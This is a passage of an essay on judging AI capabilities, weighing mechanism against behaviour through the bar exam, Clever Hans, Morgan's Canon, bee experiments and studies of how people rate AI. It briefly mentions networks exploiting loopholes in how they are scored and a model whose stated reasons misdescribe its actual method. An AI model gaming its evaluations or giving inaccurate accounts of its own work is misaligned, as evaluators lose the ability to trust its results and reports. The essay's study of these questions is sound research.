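A better reason to care about mechanism, whatever our words mean, is that it affects what we can infer from a test result. The American bar exam includes 200 multiple-choice questions and some written work. Legal practice doesn't consist of answering such questions, yet we accept a pass as evidence that someone is fit to practise because we know a good deal about how people pass. They read closely, remember the law and apply it to unfamiliar facts, and they'll need the same abilities with clients. Few people could memorise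 enough answers to pass without them.

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam in 2023. Concluding from this that it could do a lawyer's work takes two steps, and only the second depends on mechanism. The first step is from the exam's questions to other questions of the same kind. Shieber's sampling argument justifies this step for any system, as long as the questions are randomly selected and new to the system. The second step is from exam questions to the rest of the job, which includes getting facts from a reluctant client. The exam doesn't sample this work, so statistics on exam questions can't support the second step. For human candidates, the step is justified because they use the same abilities in the exam and the job.

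Experience with human candidates gives us some idea of the probability that someone who passes the exam can do the rest of the job. That estimate is based on people who pass in the way people do, so we can't apply it to a system that passes in some other way. We don't yet have an estimate for the system, and its probability might be lower or higher than the human one.

The different mechanism removes a reason to believe that the system can do the job, but it isn't evidence that the system can't. Similarly, if you notice that a thermometer reading 30 degrees is hanging in direct sun, you can no longer rely on it as evidence of a warm day, but you haven't learned that the day is cold.

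Harding and Sharadin similarly warn that evaluators who give models the same tests as people can't rely on the same assumptions. Many people who write enthusiastic reports of exam results ignore this and infer from a model's pass what they would infer from a person's. The mechanistic chauvinist makes the opposite mistake and treats the failure of that inference as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Both can correct their mistakes by testing the model on the other tasks the job involves.

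The argument also applies only when a claim goes beyond what the test sampled. If a firm tries a model on several thousand of the contracts it needs reviewed, and lawyers check the results, the firm doesn't have to infer from an exam score that the model can do the work. How the model reviews contracts may still matter if the contracts change.

### "It only predicts the next token"

A much more common argument from mechanism is that a language model only predicts the next token and therefore cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. People who argue this way confuse the training objective with what the trained model does. They also overlook the later stages of training, which optimise a chatbot for things other than predicting text, such as giving answers that people prefer. The first mistake is more serious, because even a model without those later stages might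 have learned to reason in order to predict text.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines the larger family of arguments that includes this one. These arguments use a model's causal history (how it was trained or how it produces its output) to undermine the inference from its behaviour to some mental capacity. Some are meant to show that the capacity is superfluous, since we can explain a correct answer as next-token prediction without supposing that the model reasoned. Others are meant to show that the history rules the capacity out.

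The argument that a deflationary explanation makes a capability claim superfluous works only if the two explanations compete and the deflationary one is better. Often they don't compete. Explaining why someone reached for a glass by describing the firing of neurons doesn't show that the person wasn't thirsty. A sceptic who thinks that matrix multiplication rules out reasoning has to explain why the firing of neurons doesn't. In training, predicting the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can itself be a small exercise in logic. Training on such examples doesn't prevent a model from learning to reason, though it doesn't guarantee that it will.

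When the explanations do compete, the sceptic usually appeals to simplicity. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and "it predicts the next token" is a poor explanation because it fits every possible output, right or wrong. "It has a theory of mind" at least implies that the model will do well on other tests of the same ability. The sceptical hypothesis "it is matching superficial patterns" predicts the opposite, but next-token training is compatible with either hypothesis.

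They underrate the training objective, though. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned from it that models should do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter, and they found this in GPT-4. Evaluators can therefore use the objective to help decide where to look for failures. More specific facts about training are more useful. If the test questions and their answers were in the training text, the model may have memorised the answers instead of working them out. Grzankowski and colleagues also allow that a superfluity argument may succeed against a model's reports of conscious experience, since it learned from text full of such reports.

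Arguments for ruling out a capacity need more support. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a language model's text cannot be based on any representation of the reader's state of mind, because training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think and want in the course of predicting what they write, and more plausibly still when trainers reward it for responses that people prefer. To rule this out, the sceptic has to show both that the model has learned no such representations and that understanding requires a history of sharing thoughts with a listener. Cognitive science cannot currently settle the second point. But Grzankowski and colleagues' reply only keeps the possibility open, and researchers have to study a given model to find out whether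 it has learned to represent its reader.

### Doing without mechanism altogether

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think we don't have to wait for such studies. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from the everyday observation that ChatGPT answers questions, rather than from computational details or a theory of what minds are. They then add plausible links between capacities, such as that answering implies knowledge, knowledge implies belief and action implies intention, until they have attributed the full set of capacities to the model. When critics list things that models lack, such as a body, Cappelen and Dever reply either that models don't lack them or that thinking doesn't require them. They often support the second reply by pointing out that some people lack a capacity most people have, and we still accept that they think.

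The argument depends mostly on its opening observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and "answers" has a weaker and a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, the speaking clock answers a caller because the right words come back, but nobody concludes that the clock knows the time. If ChatGPT answers only in this sense, the link to knowledge fails. In the stronger sense, answering does imply knowledge, but then we can't simply observe that ChatGPT has answered, because this is what the sceptic disputes. Cappelen and Dever defend their starting point against the charge that it is loose talk, but their argument then depends on that defence, when plain observation was supposed to be enough.

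Judging whether a model has answered a question also raises the same reliability problem as the bar exam. We are good at recognising when other people have answered a question, but we learned to do this among people. Anyone who saw only "23 + 34" and "57" would say that Harding and Sharadin's obedient model had answered.

Cappelen and Dever could fairly respond that we don't inspect the brains of the people we talk to either. But we have long experience of judging from a person's answers how far to trust the next one. Our experience with models is recent, though growing quickly. A more cautious policy would treat everyday attributions as a starting point that evidence can overturn. Grzankowski and colleagues defend something like this for beliefs and desires, on undemanding accounts of what those are. They mention people taken in by ELIZA as a case where the evidence does overturn the attribution.

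### The human yardstick

A sceptic may still object that human cognition is our only standard of comparison. On this view, we learned words such as "reasoning" and "belief" from human cases, so applying them to a process unlike any human one changes their meaning.

It is hard to decide which features of a human capability another system must share to have that capability. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that on a very detailed theory of belief, this discomfort is part of believing, so a system that never felt it might have no beliefs. On a very loose theory, a chess computer has beliefs. We can't choose between these theories by looking at humans, because in humans the discomfort and the other features of belief occur together.

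The philosopher Alexandria Boyle's notion of "investigative kinds" helps clarify what a capability claim says about mechanism. An investigative kind is a group of things that researchers provisionally put together because its clearest members resemble one another, while they look for what explains the resemblance. What they find can change which things belong in the group. For example, people had a concept of plants long before they had biology, and it included kelp, but biologists later removed kelp while keeping most of the group.

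Millière and Rathkopf accept that the study of reasoning must start with people, but if reasoning is an investigative kind, it doesn't have to end there. Researchers might discover that what explains human success at a task is also present in a model that looks very different. They might also discover that the model succeeds for unrelated reasons and that what it does needs its own word, in which case they would still have to find out what the model can do.

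The human standard is also less uniform than the objection assumes. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, note that the way people express a theory of mind varies with culture and between neurological types. People even add in different ways. Those with long abacus training can add by moving beads on an imagined abacus, and this still counts as being able to add.

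## Lessons from research on animal minds

For more than a century, psychologists who study animals have had to judge the abilities of creatures whose brains differ from ours, and they have both overestimated and underestimated them. According to Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, much of this work assumes that cognition can arise in many structurally different systems if their parts are arranged in the right way. They call this the cognition thesis. Someone who accepts it can't rule out cognition in an octopus that opens a jar just because the octopus lacks a human brain, but still has to find out how the octopus does it.

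### Clever Hans

In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to tap out numbers with his forefoot, and Hans seemed able to add, read, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. Hans also answered questions from other people, which made a deliberate trick by von Osten less likely.

*Clever Hans* describes how Pfungst tested whether the horse could answer when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 when nobody present could. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst repeated each sum immediately with the total known to the questioners, and Hans got 29 of 31 right, so a bad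 mood or tiredness can't explain the failures.

Hans was evidently getting something from the questioner. He did just as well when Pfungst didn't ask a question, so he wasn't relying on its sound. Pfungst then fitted him with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both conditions, so discomfort doesn't explain the difference.

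Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began tapping. When Hans reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without realising it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and got the answer 14. He also found that slightly late head movements explained the mistakes in which admirers had seen signs of thought, such as when Hans seemed about to tap once too often and then corrected himself.

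This discovery rightly ended the claim that Hans could do arithmetic, because his method produces a sum only if somebody in view has already worked it out, not because people add differently. A horse that added by some bizarre method of its own would have passed the whispering test. Hans's failure on that test was enough to refute the claim, and the signal explained why he failed it and where else he would fail. For example, he answered accurately up to three and a half metres from the questioner, but never beyond four and a half. Hans did have a real and impressive ability to react, in about a third of a second, to movements that uninformed onlookers never noticed.

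### Morgan's Canon

In 1894 Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a founder of comparative psychology, wrote that we should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. This rule, now called Morgan's Canon, was meant to keep psychologists from crediting animals with more understanding than they have. Morgan's dog, for example, learned to open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and could have repeated what worked without understanding latches.

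Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science), though people often treat his Canon as a preference for the simpler explanation. He thought it was often simpler to explain an animal's behaviour in the way we would explain our own.

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, distinguishes several versions of the rule. In a cautious version, researchers should not accept the higher explanation until they have ruled out the lower ones, and can leave the question open in the meantime. In a stronger version, they should accept the lower explanation whenever both fit the data. Fitzpatrick objects that the stronger version draws a conclusion from a lack of evidence. It also makes researchers more likely to underrate animals, which is as much an error as overrating them. He uses the term "armchair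 denialism" for thinking up a possible lower explanation and then treating it as true. Critics of language models do the same when they assume memorisation without checking for it.

In *Parsimony and models of animal minds*, Sober describes the Canon as a preference between two models that fit the data equally well. He argues that this preference needs an empirical justification, because simplicity can favour either side. Suppose chimpanzees and people solve a problem in the same way. Crediting chimpanzees with a human-like ability attributes a more sophisticated process to them, but it may require fewer evolutionary changes, since both species could have inherited the ability from a common ancestor. Sober concluded that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", which Millière and Rathkopf quote in arguing against correcting one bias with another.

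Sober has since defended Morgan's reasoning, though not the rule itself. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, point out that Morgan assumed that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If both assumptions are true, behaviour that the lower faculty can already produce is a poor sign of the higher one. Neither assumption obviously holds for a neural network, which gets its abilities from training. Anyone who applies the Canon to a language model therefore needs other grounds for doing so, such as evidence that the test questions were in the model's training text.

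A well-supported explanation in terms of simpler processes doesn't always count against an ability. *Associative Mechanisms Allow for Social Learning and Cultural Transmission of String Pulling* describes bumblebees that learned to pull a string to drag an artificial flower from under a transparent table. Untrained bees could pick up the skill by watching a skilled one. The researchers think simple learning by association is enough to explain how the skill spreads, but the bees can still get the flower out. Hans's claim to arithmetic failed because his mechanism couldn't add, and it would still have failed if that mechanism had been sophisticated.

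### Denying too much

The primatologist Frans de Waal called the opposite of anthropomorphism "anthropodenial". Gilestro defines it as rejecting in advance any hypothesis that gives animals human-like mental features, whatever their behaviour. De Waal argued that when two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest view is that they have similar motives. Because this argument depends on shared ancestry, it is good for chimpanzees, weaker for bees, and doesn't apply to language models. People can make the same mistake about machines, but de Waal's argument doesn't explain why it would be a mistake.

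A related bias does carry over to AI. Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* for our tendency to combine two errors: defining a vague term for a mental capacity by what humans can do, and overestimating what humans typically do.

His main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Researchers on both sides agree that chimpanzees have had some success in responding to what others can see in competitive tasks, but have largely failed in cooperative ones. Sceptics led by Daniel Povinelli say that a real theory of mind requires an abstract ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. But Povinelli concedes that people don't rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with one another. By his standard, a good deal of ordinary human social understanding would not count as theory of mind either.

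Buckner accepts research on the more abstract ability but objects when researchers call it the only "genuine" kind without arguing for that definition. His remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote that any hypothesis about a mental operation common to people and animals should apply to both. In practice, this means judging people and animals by the same criteria and with equal scepticism.

Researchers who compare humans with animals or AI systems should test both under comparable conditions. Buckner cites a review by Christophe Boesch which found that experimenters had often tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees behind Plexiglas with strangers. Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar mismatch in research on language models. One study found that people did better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions,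 practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

### Buckner on neural networks

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applies the idea to four common criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, that slightly altered images fool them, that nobody can see how they reach their decisions, and that they exploit loopholes in how we score them. He argues that in each case the critics compare the network with an idealised person.

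Critics who complain that AI needs far more data than humans may count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in roughly ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes provides at least 6,000 views, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks a fair count might run to tens of thousands. Counting this way does less to close the gap in his other example, the Go program AlphaGo, which played more than 100 million games against itself. He estimates that its human opponent, Lee Sedol, can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, so Lee would have had to replay each one 2,000 times in his head to match AlphaGo's total. Still, AlphaGo can play Go, however many games it needed to learn. Its slow learning is a reason to doubt that it would pick up a new game quickly, which is a different capability.

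On altered images, Buckner cites experiments in which Zhou and Firestone showed people pictures that look like meaningless patterns but that networks confidently label as objects. When people had to choose from a list of labels, they could guess the network's choice with high accuracy. The networks had also had to choose a label, whereas a person can normally say that a picture shows nothing in particular. As for hidden reasoning, experimenters have secretly swapped the option a person chose for another, and most people readily explained why they had picked the substitute.

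Buckner's reply about loopholes is less convincing. Players of the video game *Fallout 4* found they could gain experience points by building and dismantling copper statues, and some did so for twelve hours straight. Buckner rightly says we don't conclude that these players have misunderstood the game, but we usually know from the rest of their play that they can play it properly. A network that has found a loophole may have learned nothing else. The comparison shows that exploiting a loophole doesn't rule out having the capability, but an evaluator still has to close the loophole and retest the network.

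Buckner deliberately left out language, causal reasoning, and the transfer of skills to radically different tasks, so his four replies don't settle the main disputes about language models. His method still applies to these models, though. People also make mistakes on reasoning tests, and researchers can measure how often instead of assuming a perfect human score.

### Bumblebees and a ball

A bee's brain has about a million neurons. Gilestro, who studies insects, writes that scientists once thought it too simple for anything beyond reflexes. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) tested bees on a task unlike their normal foraging, in which they had to move a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar solution. In the first experiment, the researchers demonstrated the task with a model bee on a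 transparent stick. Over ten rounds the bees became faster and took shorter paths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Even bumblebees can learn to use tools, scientists show* (2017).

The next experiment, as described by Nature Today, compared three groups of bees. Some watched a trained bee move the furthest of several balls to the centre. Others saw a "ghost" demonstration, in which a hidden magnet moved the ball. The rest saw no demonstration and found the ball at the centre with the reward. These controls separate the effect of watching another bee from the effects of seeing a ball move and of finding sugar beside one. Bees that had watched another bee learned best. The ghost demonstration helped less, and only a few bees in the third group worked out the task on their own.

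The most informative result was that most of the bees that succeeded after watching a demonstration did not copy it exactly. The demonstrator had moved the furthest ball, but they used one closer to the centre, which took less work. They did this even when the closest ball was a different colour from the one they had seen. Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins* reported that some also walked backwards with the ball, although the demonstrator had walked forwards.

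The bees' behaviour has more modest explanations. Dave Goulson, a bumblebee researcher who was not involved, told Science News (*Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*) that bees naturally drag nesting material backwards, so the movement may not have been new to them. A bee might also just prefer the nearest ball. These are good reasons not to say that the bees understood the task, but the bees could still get a ball to the centre when its position and colour had changed.

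That ability covers a narrow range of tasks, and bees' flexibility has limits. In a later experiment, reported in *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, bees had to choose the ball that matched the colour of the platform. The associations they had already learned affected how well they applied this rule to new cases.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

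Loukola's bees had seen a few demonstrations chosen by the researchers, whereas a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which may include the test itself. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* points out that AI systems can also pass exams designed for people by retrieving similar material or exploiting shortcuts. Some systems that read medical scans have used such shortcuts.

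Copying is therefore more likely to explain a model's right answer than a bee's success with a ball. A sceptic can ask for stronger evidence of novelty from the model without applying a double standard, because the two have such different histories. But treating any learning from people as disqualifying would be a double standard. Gilestro notes that critics hold training data against models but don't hold education against people. The bees also learned from a demonstrator, and they earned credit by doing something the demonstrator hadn't done.

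Pfungst's main control also needs changing for AI models. He could cut Hans off from the answer by making sure that nobody present knew it. An evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't give it away in the wording of the question, but the model may still have seen it in training. The evaluator needs a question that nobody had answered in writing when the model was trained, or a familiar question altered so that the recorded answer is now wrong. The altered question works like the bee experiment, in which a bee that copied the demonstrator would have chosen the furthest ball.

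In some ways, models are easier to study than animals. Pfungst had one horse, which tried to tear itself loose when he tied it up, and its owner kept trying to interrupt his experiments. Researchers can ask the same model thousands of questions, start it from the same state each time, and record or change what happens inside it. They therefore have less excuse than Morgan's successors for assuming by default that a less sophisticated process explains the behavior.

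## Evidence on how people and researchers judge AI performance

An accusation of mechanistic chauvinism needs evidence about how evaluators judge. The most direct evidence would come from experiments that show people the same performance but tell them different things about what produced it. Researchers have often varied the source, telling one group that a person did the work and another that an AI did. They seem to have varied what they say about how the work was done much less. This matters because someone can mark work down for coming from an AI without knowing anything about how the AI works.

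### The same work with a different label

Millet, Buehler and colleagues, in *Defending humankind*, ran four experiments on art with 1,708 people. Participants liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI. They also thought it less creative, and the gap was wider among people who believed that only humans can be creative. But liking a picture is a poor measure of what its maker can do. Many people value a painting partly for the work someone put into it, just as they prefer an original to a perfect copy.

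Advice is a better test, because good advice is useful whoever gives it. In experiments with more than 3,000 Americans, Robert Böhm and colleagues (2023) showed people advice on social and personal problems. Participants who knew that ChatGPT had written the advice considered its author less competent, but they thought no less of the advice itself and were just as willing to follow it.

That looks like bias, since the participants gave less credit for the same performance. It could also be caution, since we can infer less about an unfamiliar system than about a person from one good answer or a pass in the bar exam. To tell which, researchers would have to ask participants to predict how well the person or AI would do on further problems, then compare the predictions with the results.

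Source labels don't always have much effect on how people judge a text. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75% of the time. Overall, they didn't agree more with either source, although their beliefs about who wrote a justification had some influence on their agreement.

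### Changing ideas of what is human

People may also respond to a capable machine by changing what they value in humans. Santoro and Monin (2023) had people rate humans and AI on 20 human attributes. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for some attributes and large for others, such as personality and morality. About 800 new participants then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees. Those who read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human.

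Santoro and Monin called this the AI Effect. Computer scientists already used the name for a similar habit among AI's critics, which Gilestro illustrates with a saying associated with Larry Tesler, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Santoro and Monin's experiment is only indirect evidence of that habit, because participants were saying what makes us human, and someone can decide that morality matters more than logic while accepting that a machine is good at logic. The effect may also fade. A post about the research on the blog of SPSP, a society of social psychologists, raises the possibility that people who use AI every day no longer feel threatened by its advances.

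Gilestro's main example of shifting criteria is the Turing test. He cites an experiment in which judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time, and complains that people then redescribed the test as a measure of deception or fluency. He concedes that many philosophers had rejected the test long before. Showing that critics changed their criteria would require statements from the same critics before and after the result. Even then, they may have changed them because they learned something, as chess computers gave people good reason to stop believing that playing grandmaster chess requires general intelligence.

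### Telling people how the system works

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that come closest to testing whether people discount AI capabilities because of the mechanisms behind them. In the first, 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of three short videos or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as possible companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

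Chen and colleagues found that the machine video did not lower the ratings, as it should have if learning about the mechanism made people dismissive. Only the companion video made a difference, raising the average rating to 2.76, against 2.40 in the other groups. The companion group's average was also higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning and remembering, at 5.00 against 4.47. People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48), and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted.

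In the second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Some of its answers contradicted themselves. One described scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible, and then as completely banned. People who had seen the machine video were less likely to accept contradictory answers. They were responding to a visible fault in the answer, as a good evaluator should.

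These results are evidence against the simple view that knowing how a model works makes people deny what it can do, but they aren't conclusive. The video didn't contrast the model's method with a human one, and participants in the first experiment rated language models in general, without watching one succeed at anything. All three videos also included the same short explanation of how models learn from data.

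A simple, more direct experiment would show two groups the same page of a program's correct sums. One group would be told that the program lines up columns and carries, and the other that it moves points around a helix. Both groups would then be asked whether the program can add and how many longer sums it would get right. A lower estimate from the helix group would point to the evidential kind of chauvinism. If the groups gave the same estimate but the helix group still denied that the program could add, that would point to the definitional kind.

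Teaching can change how people explain a model's mistakes. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model themselves. Beforehand, they often gave mistaken explanations for false or nonsensical output, for instance that the model searches the web. Afterward, mentions of such misconceptions fell from 37 to 10, and students wrote more about too little training data or too short a training run. These explanations reflect a better understanding and also suggest how to improve the model.

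### What researchers believe

In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

The 49% are not necessarily mechanistic chauvinists. Some may have thought, like Floridi, that a system needs its own access to the world before its words mean anything, which is an objection to one particular difference between models and humans. The question was also about understanding, so a respondent could answer no and still expect such a model to translate and summarise very well. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it records what researchers expected of such systems before most people had used one. To find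 out how many researchers are chauvinists, a survey would have to ask why they deny a capability and what result would change their minds.

### The dispute over "simulated" judgement

Published studies are more revealing than surveys in one respect, because researchers have to give reasons for their verdicts. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to classify 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models received the text of each homepage but no definition of reliability. The researchers compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, which assesses news sites against explicit standards.

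The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did less well on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% of the reliable sites and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Since just over half the sites were reliable, Llama's agreement across the whole set must have been between about 75% and 80%.

A separate experiment compared how 50 Italian volunteers and a system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the reliability of news sites. The volunteers, none of whom had training in checking sources, each chose five criteria from a list of six and ranked them. Each then judged six Italian news sites after reading up to two articles on each. The Gemini system followed the same steps, and the comparison covered the 27 sites it could open. The volunteers' judgments matched NewsGuard's ratings no better than chance. The Gemini system identified all the unreliable sites but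 was less accurate on the reliable ones, and it rejected 77% of the sites that the volunteers had called reliable.

Loru and colleagues conclude that the models' agreement with experts may hide a different process, in which associations between words replace reasoning about evidence. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility takes the place of checking. They give several reasons:

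- The models justified their ratings with a recurring set of keywords. Politically charged words such as "deep state" went with unreliable sites, and "local news" with reliable ones.
- The models did nearly as well without seeing the page. Given only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage.
- The models wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning sites more often than reliable sites of the centre or left.
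- Gemini and the volunteers both ranked factual accuracy first, but Gemini put transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, while the volunteers often put it last.

Gilestro argues that the paper applies a double standard. He says that the models agreed with the experts 85–97% of the time while people performed at chance, but that the paper treats the models' success as an illusion and the people's failure as merely a different method.

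Gilestro's account mixes up two experiments. The 85–97% figure covers only the six models' ratings of unreliable English-language sites, a test the volunteers never took. A rater who called every site unreliable would score 100% on that measure, and Gemini leaned toward calling sites unreliable in the experiment the volunteers did take. Gilestro also quotes the abstract as saying that models "rely on" word associations, when it says they "may rely" on them, although the paper's conclusion makes the claim without that caution. Loru and colleagues are also more critical of human judgment than he suggests, since they say that non-experts often use surface cues and intuition.

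Still, the paper does apply a double standard, though Gilestro doesn't use the clearest example of it. Loru and colleagues write that the volunteers' choice to rank factual accuracy first "likely reflects deliberative reasoning", but they attribute the same choice by Gemini to word associations learned in training. They didn't measure the process behind the ranking in either case. They cite earlier research on how people reason about news, but these volunteers had just failed to tell reliable sites from unreliable ones. Gemini and the volunteers differed most on the criterion of who owns a site, and this doesn't help the case against the model either, because professional fact-checkers look into ownership.

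The keywords are also weak evidence. A model's stated reasons can be a poor guide to its method, as when Claude described carrying the one. Loru and colleagues themselves call the keywords indirect evidence. The result with bare web addresses is stronger evidence, because it shows that the models could often reach a verdict without the page. But a media analyst could also rate a well-known newspaper from its address. Relying on an outlet's reputation is a problem mainly when the outlet is new or has changed.

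The best defence of Loru and colleagues begins with the fact that they tie a specific claim about mechanism to political errors that an editor or regulator would care about. A model that judges partly by vocabulary should mistake sober right-leaning journalism for conspiracy sites that use some of the same words, and the models made errors in that direction. The researchers also say that they aimed to study how models apply standards, not to decide whether models could replace human raters, and that the difference in process "does not diminish the utility" of the models. On this defence, "judgement" means applying standards to evidence, and a verdict can be correct even if it is reached in another way.

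That defence supports the warning about political skew but not the broader claim that the models have only an illusion of knowledge, since the study didn't establish what the models were doing when they were right. The researchers seem to have become more careful. In a preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), they wrote that language models work "with no awareness, intentionality, or abstraction". In the published paper, they replaced this with a milder remark about different patterns of evaluation.

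### Evidence of giving too much credit

The evidence that people overestimate AI is at least as good. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which 301 participants read models' answers to factual questions, along with explanations, and judged how likely the answers were to be right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

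Fluent language probably has a lot to do with why people attribute minds to AI models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds, and suggest that coherent replies can give the impression of a mind even to someone who knows that a computer produced them. Cappelen and Dever observe that the impression of talking to someone soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with modern models. Freire and colleagues reply that better conversation might simply strengthen the illusion. This is a fair reply to an argument based on impressions, but it leaves open whether modern models also have more of the abilities that people attribute to them, which ELIZA plainly lacked.

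Researchers use human-like language too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, measured how often. Their method hides a term such as "the model" in a sentence and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = log(P_human / P_non-human),

where P_human is the probability of "he" or "she" and P_non-human the probability of "it". A positive score means that the sentence treats the system more like a person. Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if it had at least one such sentence. Among 158,847 computer science abstracts, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among those about large language models it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

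These figures measure how authors word their claims. An author who writes that a model "struggles to remember names" may have tested its memory thoroughly and chosen the verb for convenience, but the wording would get the same score if the claim were unsupported. The share may also have risen because models now do more of the things that human verbs describe. In a separate collection of computational linguistics papers, studies of how models work internally had some of the highest rates, so knowing about mechanism evidently doesn't stop people from writing this way.

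Ibrahim and Cheng also argue that researchers who think of models as people tend to assume that human methods are best for models and that human tests are the right way to measure them. These assumptions may lead researchers both to give a model too much credit for passing an exam written for people and to overlook a good method because it isn't human. For example, many researchers have tried to improve models' reasoning by getting them to write out steps in ordinary language, but some newer systems reason partly in their internal states, without putting each step into words.

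### Whether anyone thinks every difference disqualifies

Taken literally, mechanistic chauvinism counts any substantive difference from humans against an AI system, and it is hard to find anyone who defends that view. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull came close to defending it in a 2023 newspaper essay that described language models as stuck in a "nonhuman phase of cognitive evolution". Gilestro interprets the essay as claiming that no possible output could show understanding. But the three objected to a particular difference, which is that the models learn statistical patterns while people, according to the essay's theory, have a grammar made of rules.

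Some of the researchers behind "epistemia" also come close. One of them wrote in Scientific American that language models often match human answers "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning", and that they cannot carry out the steps a person takes to judge a claim. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that leading models now routinely pass the Turing test, then lists ways their judgements differ from ours, including that they have no experience of the world and no motives. Such a list supports the conclusion that models lack an ability only if someone shows which differences would make a model fail, and at which tasks.

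Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, cites Loru and colleagues for the principle that similar output doesn't imply a similar process. The principle is correct, and Capraro uses it to warn people against concluding that they think like language models. Concluding that a model lacks an ability because its process differs from a human's is a separate inference, and Capraro doesn't always make it. He describes language models as remarkably strong at producing grammatical and coherent text but weaker at using language in the world.

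Mechanistic chauvinism is probably rare as a doctrine, but it may be much more common as a habit when researchers interpret particular results. For example, Loru and colleagues attributed the same ranking to reasoning in people and to word association in Gemini. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. Researchers could do so by collecting papers in which people and models gave the same answer, removing the labels that show which is which, and asking independent readers whether the evidence supports the different explanations.

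## Experiments that vary the test

Altering a test is the most direct way to find out whether an unfamiliar method is general. The evaluator changes the test so that the intended skill still works but a suspected shortcut doesn't, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Clever Hans. A system that relies on the shortcut should then fail, while one with a general method should still succeed, even if no person would use that method.

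A failure is weak evidence against the skill unless a system with the skill would probably have passed. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have the skill or to be using the shortcut. If systems using the shortcut fail the altered test 90% of the time and skilled systems fail it 10% of the time, a failure makes the shortcut nine times as likely as the skill. But if the change also makes the questions confusing, so that skilled systems fail 60% of the time, a failure makes the shortcut only one and a half times as likely. Many disputes about altered tests concern how often a skilled system would fail them.

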